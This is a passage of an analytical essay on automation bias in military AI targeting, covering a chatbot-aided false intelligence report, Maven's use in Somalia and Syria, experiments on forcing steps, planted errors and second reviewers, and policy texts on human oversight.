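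Every part of this account comes from anonymous sources. Ynet attributes the advanced preparations to all four of CNN's sources, but in the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), only two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and another person said that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Central Command gave no immediate comment.

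Officials caught the error just before the operation, when they looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had helped produce it. They called off the boarding. CNN's sources do not explain what prompted the closer look. Somebody may have doubted the claim about the cargo, or the prospect of a clash with China may have led officials to recheck everything, which they could not have done for each of 1,000 targets in Iran.

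Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That may fit the analyst, who circulated a wrong answer, but nobody has reported what the analyst checked before sending it. It is a worse fit for the officers who received the report, since they apparently did not know it relied on AI. They trusted a document in a familiar format from a colleague, much as the captain's adviser on the *Vincennes* trusted reports that the airliner was diving. Warning the officers not to trust computers too much would not have helped, because they thought they were reading an analyst's work.

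Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not explain how uncertain they were or where their data came from. AI makes it easier to sound confident and harder to see the sources. In this case, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers are more likely to question a doubtful answer in a chat window than the same answer in an official format, which looks as if a trained person has already checked it.

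Haste probably didn't cause the original mistake, because a ship takes days to cross an ocean and the analyst had time to write a report. Bad data is a better explanation, since the analyst received a false answer and passed it on. The outcome gives some support to Sharkey's belief in deliberation, because people found the error once they stopped to examine the evidence behind the report. They could do so only because that evidence still existed. The episode doesn't show how many other AI-written reports passed without a second look.

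### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Single cases cannot show whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published with The Intercept on November 18, examines this question in Somalia, where US forces had conducted a covert campaign of raids and drone strikes for more than a decade. Maven's image-recognition software reached a US base there in December 2017, a date the analysis takes from a new book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The analysis reports that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

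The increase after December 2017 shows that the software did not make the campaign safe, but it does not show that the software caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so Shabibi cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Command policy could also explain the increase on its own. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and Maven's integration lead told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan.

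Total civilian deaths can also mislead if the number of strikes changes. Suppose a force kills four civilians in 20 strikes before it gets new software and nine in 60 strikes afterwards. Civilian deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. The software might have made each strike more accurate, or commanders might have chosen easier targets. The software might also have made the extra 40 strikes possible, in which case it contributed to more deaths even if it improved accuracy. A useful comparison would measure deaths per strike on similar targets in the same months, with and without Maven. It would also estimate how many strikes would not have happened without Maven.

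The finding of no evidence of reduced harm is better supported. Advocates of such software often say it will spare civilians, but the public record on Somalia contains nothing to support that claim. This is only weak evidence that the software failed to spare civilians, because the Pentagon keeps secret the records that could show a benefit.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in which the software's role is clearer. US forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released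 the results of a second review.

Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander may have been wrong to treat the people inside as a threat. This fits Sharkey and Brehm's point that recognising an object does not make it a legitimate target. Haste is a more plausible explanation here than in Minab, because a vehicle near a raid might reach the soldiers within a minute or two. The commander apparently knew about the vehicle only because of Maven, and had to decide what to do about it while nearly all the cameras that could have helped were pointing elsewhere.

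## Trials of remedies and the rules that call for them

Researchers and armed forces have proposed many ways to help supervisors catch a machine's mistakes, such as making them decide before they see its advice or limiting how many cases they review. A fair trial of such a remedy has to count the wrong advice people reject, the right advice they reject, and the time they spend. Counting only the wrong advice they reject can make a remedy look better than it is, since an officer who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score while also rejecting all the right ones.

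### Steps that interrupt automatic reasoning

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", steps built into a task to interrupt automatic reasoning and prompt deliberation. Doctors use similar steps, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

In an online experiment, 199 adults looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

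One forcing step made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another held back the suggestion for 30 seconds. The third showed it only to people who clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| Help from the AI | Right answers, all questions | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
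|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42% | 49% | – |
| **Shown at once** | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| **Shown with a forcing step** | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the scored questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. This five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, the extra caution also led people to reject some good advice.

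Whether a forcing step is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much each kind of mistake matters. If the step raises accuracy by 19 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the advice is right, it improves overall accuracy only if 19e > 5(1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate. This requires an error rate above about 21%. If a mistake caused by wrong advice is ten times as bad as a mistake made despite right advice, the step is worthwhile at any error rate above about 2.6%. On these figures, officers using a program that is wrong in one proposal out of ten would make more mistakes in total with a forcing step, but fewer that kill the wrong person.

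The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so this trial does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Better evidence comes from Swaroop's alien game, in which hurried players who answered first followed less of the poor advice and scored slightly higher. People also answered before seeing advice in the simulated drone and aircraft tasks, but those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helped.

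A 30-second delay for each name on a list of 600 would take five hours, half of a ten-hour day. An air defence operator with eight seconds to decide could not use such a delay. Answering first may take such an operator no extra time if they were already following the track when the alarm sounded.

People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them from an AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing steps as more complex, and that those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. An armed force that chose between two displays by operators' preference could easily pick the worse one.

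The benefit may also depend on the person. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing steps raised the share of answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing steps help the first group more. But both groups improved about equally at the simpler task of identifying the ingredient, which is closer to checking a target.

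*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and worsen their performance. It also describes a step that makes a doctor name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Applied to Sharkey's farmyard example, this step would require the officer to say what the long objects might be other than rifles. It directly addresses the tendency to accept the first interpretation and might take only a few seconds, but an officer in a hurry could type the same alternative every time.

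### Explanations and confidence scores

In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's explanation at once were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, although designers often hope that explanations will help people notice a machine's mistakes. The explanation listed every ingredient the AI had recognised, so a careful reader could have seen that the bread or rice was missing. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining what it says.

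Some participants also saw the AI's confidence score when it was low. They did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A confidence score can help only if it is low when the AI is wrong, and it may not be low when the error is in the AI's data. A program could report 99% confidence that a building in Minab matched its database entry, even though the entry was out of date.

Explanations worked somewhat better in Tatasciore and Loft's task with uncrewed vehicles, but they did not make up for a short deadline. Explanations seem better suited to reviewing a list than to stopping a launch.

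### Practice with a machine that fails

The strongest evidence for any kind of training comes from the Berlin students, who were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. Similarly, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

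Practice can also lead people to trust automation too much. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report on automation bias describes a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to others. A weapons crew that trains on a simulator whose computer is always right might similarly trust the real system too much. The US Army's drills before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which taught Patriot crews to trust the system, may have had this effect.

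Telling people about the danger of automation bias is less effective than letting them experience it. Skitka's lesson on the bias led students to follow fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but it did not help them catch events that the computer missed. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

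Warnings during the task are another substitute for training. In December 2023 the carmaker Tesla recalled two million cars whose drivers could misuse the automatic steering. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that Tesla required no training and that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. Four months after the recall, the US road safety agency opened an investigation into the update, whose effect was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote. They recommend qualification standards for users instead. For a weapons crew, such a standard could require each operator to catch a certain share of planted mistakes in a simulator.

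West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than young civilians did, but this comparison can't establish that military training works, as is sometimes claimed, because nobody was randomly assigned to attend West Point. All cadets learn about military technology and AI, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 year was "The Human and the Machine", but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot definitively prove" that the training made the difference. A trial would give a random half of the cadets practice with an aid that sometimes fails, then test everyone some months later. The test would include enough correct advice to show whether the trained half had become too suspicious.

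### Planted errors

A commander can also plant mistakes in the real work after training ends. Airport security uses software that adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. For targeting, a team could add entries it knows are wrong to the list an officer reviews.

Planted errors make mistakes less rare, which should give the officer more reason to look for them. The experiments on complacency support this indirectly, because people checked more carefully after a failure and when a system's reliability varied. Planted errors also let commanders measure how well the officer catches mistakes. Suppose a team adds 30 wrong entries to a list of 600 names, and the officer rejects 24 of the planted entries, or 80%. If the officer also rejects eight of the original names that later prove to be wrong, the original list probably contained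 about ten wrong names (8/0.8), of which about two got through. The estimate is rough because, with 30 planted entries, the officer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%.

The extra reviewing takes only 5% more time, but an officer who expects false entries may reject more correct ones. The team also needs a reliable way to remove every planted entry before an attack, because a mistake in that step could kill people.

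Planted errors must resemble the program's real ones, or officers will learn to spot only the fakes. Before the campaign in Iran, a useful planted error would have been a known school listed under its old description as part of a naval base. If no reviewer had rejected it, commanders would have learned that reviewers lacked the evidence to catch this kind of mistake, however carefully they worked.

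### Second reviewers

Adding a second reviewer is a powerful safeguard if the two people err independently, but a much weaker one if the same proposals mislead both. If each misses 40 of 100 wrong proposals and their errors are independent, together they should miss only 16. But if 30 of the 40 look right to anyone who reads the database and the other ten are lapses of attention, the second reviewer would catch most of the lapses and none of the 30, so about 31 wrong proposals would still get through. If either reviewer can reject a proposal and each wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, the pair will also reject nearly 10% of the correct ones.

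Two cases suggest that shared mistakes are common. Pairs of students in Skitka's simulated flights obeyed as many wrong instructions as students who worked alone. In Iraq, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command post became more confident because they all identified the same false missile. A second reviewer is likely to help more if they cannot see the first reviewer's verdict and use different evidence, such as recent photographs instead of the database entry.

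### Limits on the caseload

Limiting cases per hour gives reviewers time to check but does not give them the evidence they need. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, says the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes to follow (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of how long reviewers in the Iran war took.

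A limit might hamper a campaign less than commanders fear when most of the targets are buildings. According to O'Connor, the head of US Central Command reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If the United States had hit its first 13,000 targets in 76 days instead of 38, most of the fixed ones would still have been there. But missile launchers can move or fire while a reviewer checks the strike, so a limit would need an exception for them.

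Software also frees staff who could check targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If the corps added 100 people just to check targets, its staff would still be only about 6% the size of the earlier cell.

But caseload may not have been the main problem in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review Lavender's proposals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, limiting cases per hour would have changed little unless commanders had also required higher confidence.

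### What Central Command changed after Minab

The US military responded to the strike on the school in Minab partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026, says that Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before it authorises a strike. Pentagon officials stress that people still make the decision.

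According to Albergotti, reviewers would previously have asked for a comparison of satellite images only after noticing something odd themselves. Under the new procedure, software looks for oddities and a person investigates them. This suits people's limited attention, because software can compare the images for every target on a list of 1,000 without the lapses that boredom causes in people.

Reviewers may treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is correct, much as Skitka's students overlooked events that their computer did not report. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and that reviewers catch eight of them without the recheck. Suppose also that with the recheck, they catch 90% of the wrong targets it flags but only 10% of those it misses.

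| Wrong targets flagged | Caught with a flag | Caught without a flag | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No recheck** | – | 8 | 12 |
| **15 of 20** | 13.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| **5 of 20** | 4.5 | 1.5 | 14 |

On these invented figures, the recheck has to flag at least eight of the 20 wrong targets to do any good. False alarms also matter, because reviewers who investigate hundreds of harmless flags will have less time for the other flags and may stop taking flags seriously.

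Whether the recheck can find that many depends mainly on its data. If it reads the same database entry as the program that proposed the target, it will probably repeat the same mistake, and reviewers will become more confident because the two outputs agree. The recheck would then be no more independent than the second Patriot battery. The Decoder reports that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old and that at least two intelligence databases had no connection to the official target database. A check against newer images or a public map would add evidence that the first program lacked. Some targeting experts have proposed this, with Google Maps as one possible source.

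Open sources can also be wrong. An enemy could label a barracks as a clinic on a public map, and officers who trusted the map too much would then reject correct targets. A flag is probably most useful when it directs a reviewer to the underlying evidence. For example, a reviewer could check the note "Wall built after the date of this entry" against two dated photographs shown beside it, but would have to take a score such as "78% likely to be civilian" on trust.

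The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven cannot correct the official databases on its own. A reviewer might therefore reject a school today and find the same entry on next month's list. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab failed similarly because it never reached the relevant database.

No published results show whether the changes have reduced mistakes, and other decisions have made that harder to find out. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistakes often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which only copies existing tasks could speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest question is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Yet Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.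 Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

AI tools now also help with damage assessment, according to a Washington Post report that Defense One (2026) quotes. If the program that proposed a target also uses the same data to assess the strike, it may report that a naval building was destroyed without revealing that children were inside.

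### What the rules require of a supervisor

The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, says little about the conditions in which a supervisor works. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not define "appropriate". The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive.

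Two international texts mention automation bias by name. The Political Declaration of 2023, a non-binding statement on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, relies on training. It says, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people who use or approve the use of military AI should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. A provisional text of May 2025 from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons tells states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but does not specify which measures.

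More specific rules may follow. On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether to make them legally binding.

The United States and China also discussed AI at a summit that month. According to China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

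| Text | What it requires for the supervisor | Minimum time or caseload limit |
|---|---|---|
| **US directive, 2023 version** | Human judgement, training and understandable controls | None |
| **Political Declaration, 2023** | Training in what the system can and cannot do | None |
| **UN expert group, May 2025** | Less automation bias, by any means | None |
| **Geneva decision, November 2026** | Nothing yet | None yet |
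| **China's summit account, November 2026** | Human control, undefined | None |
| **Bessent's summit account, November 2026** | Human involvement | None |

Bessent's wording is the weakest, because a person who approved 600 names a day without looking at any evidence would still count as involved. "Human control" sounds stronger, but China's account includes no test for whether a person has it. An operator with an eight-second veto might count as in control or as a bystander, depending on the reader.

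The Political Declaration fits the experiments better because it calls for people to understand a system's limitations, and people resist wrong advice more when they have learned how a system fails. Training that taught only trust, like that of the Patriot crews, would hardly meet this standard. But a state could meet it with a lecture, and the evidence favours practice with real failures.

The UN group's text is broader and could cover every remedy described here, from answering first to limits on the caseload. Its most useful word may be "detect", because rejection rates alone do not reveal automation bias, and a commander would need planted errors or something similar to detect it. But "as much as possible" leaves a large loophole, since an armed force could argue that the pace of a campaign made longer reviews impossible, even if it had chosen that pace.

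None of these texts goes as far as Sharkey's five conditions, which include enough time to deliberate and full awareness of the target area. The drafters in Geneva would struggle to set a single minimum time for deliberation. A one-minute minimum would prevent a crew from stopping most missiles, but is far too short for investigating an old building. The drafters could write separate rules for incoming attacks and for lists of planned targets. For the lists, they might require evidence more recent than a certain date and limit the number of cases per reviewer.

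Such limits would be fairly easy to verify from a system's records, but a reviewer can look at the right evidence without processing it, as some of the Berlin students did. Inspectors would learn more from the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the share of correct targets they rejected. A government could disclose both figures without revealing any real targets, though it might be reluctant to publish a bad result.
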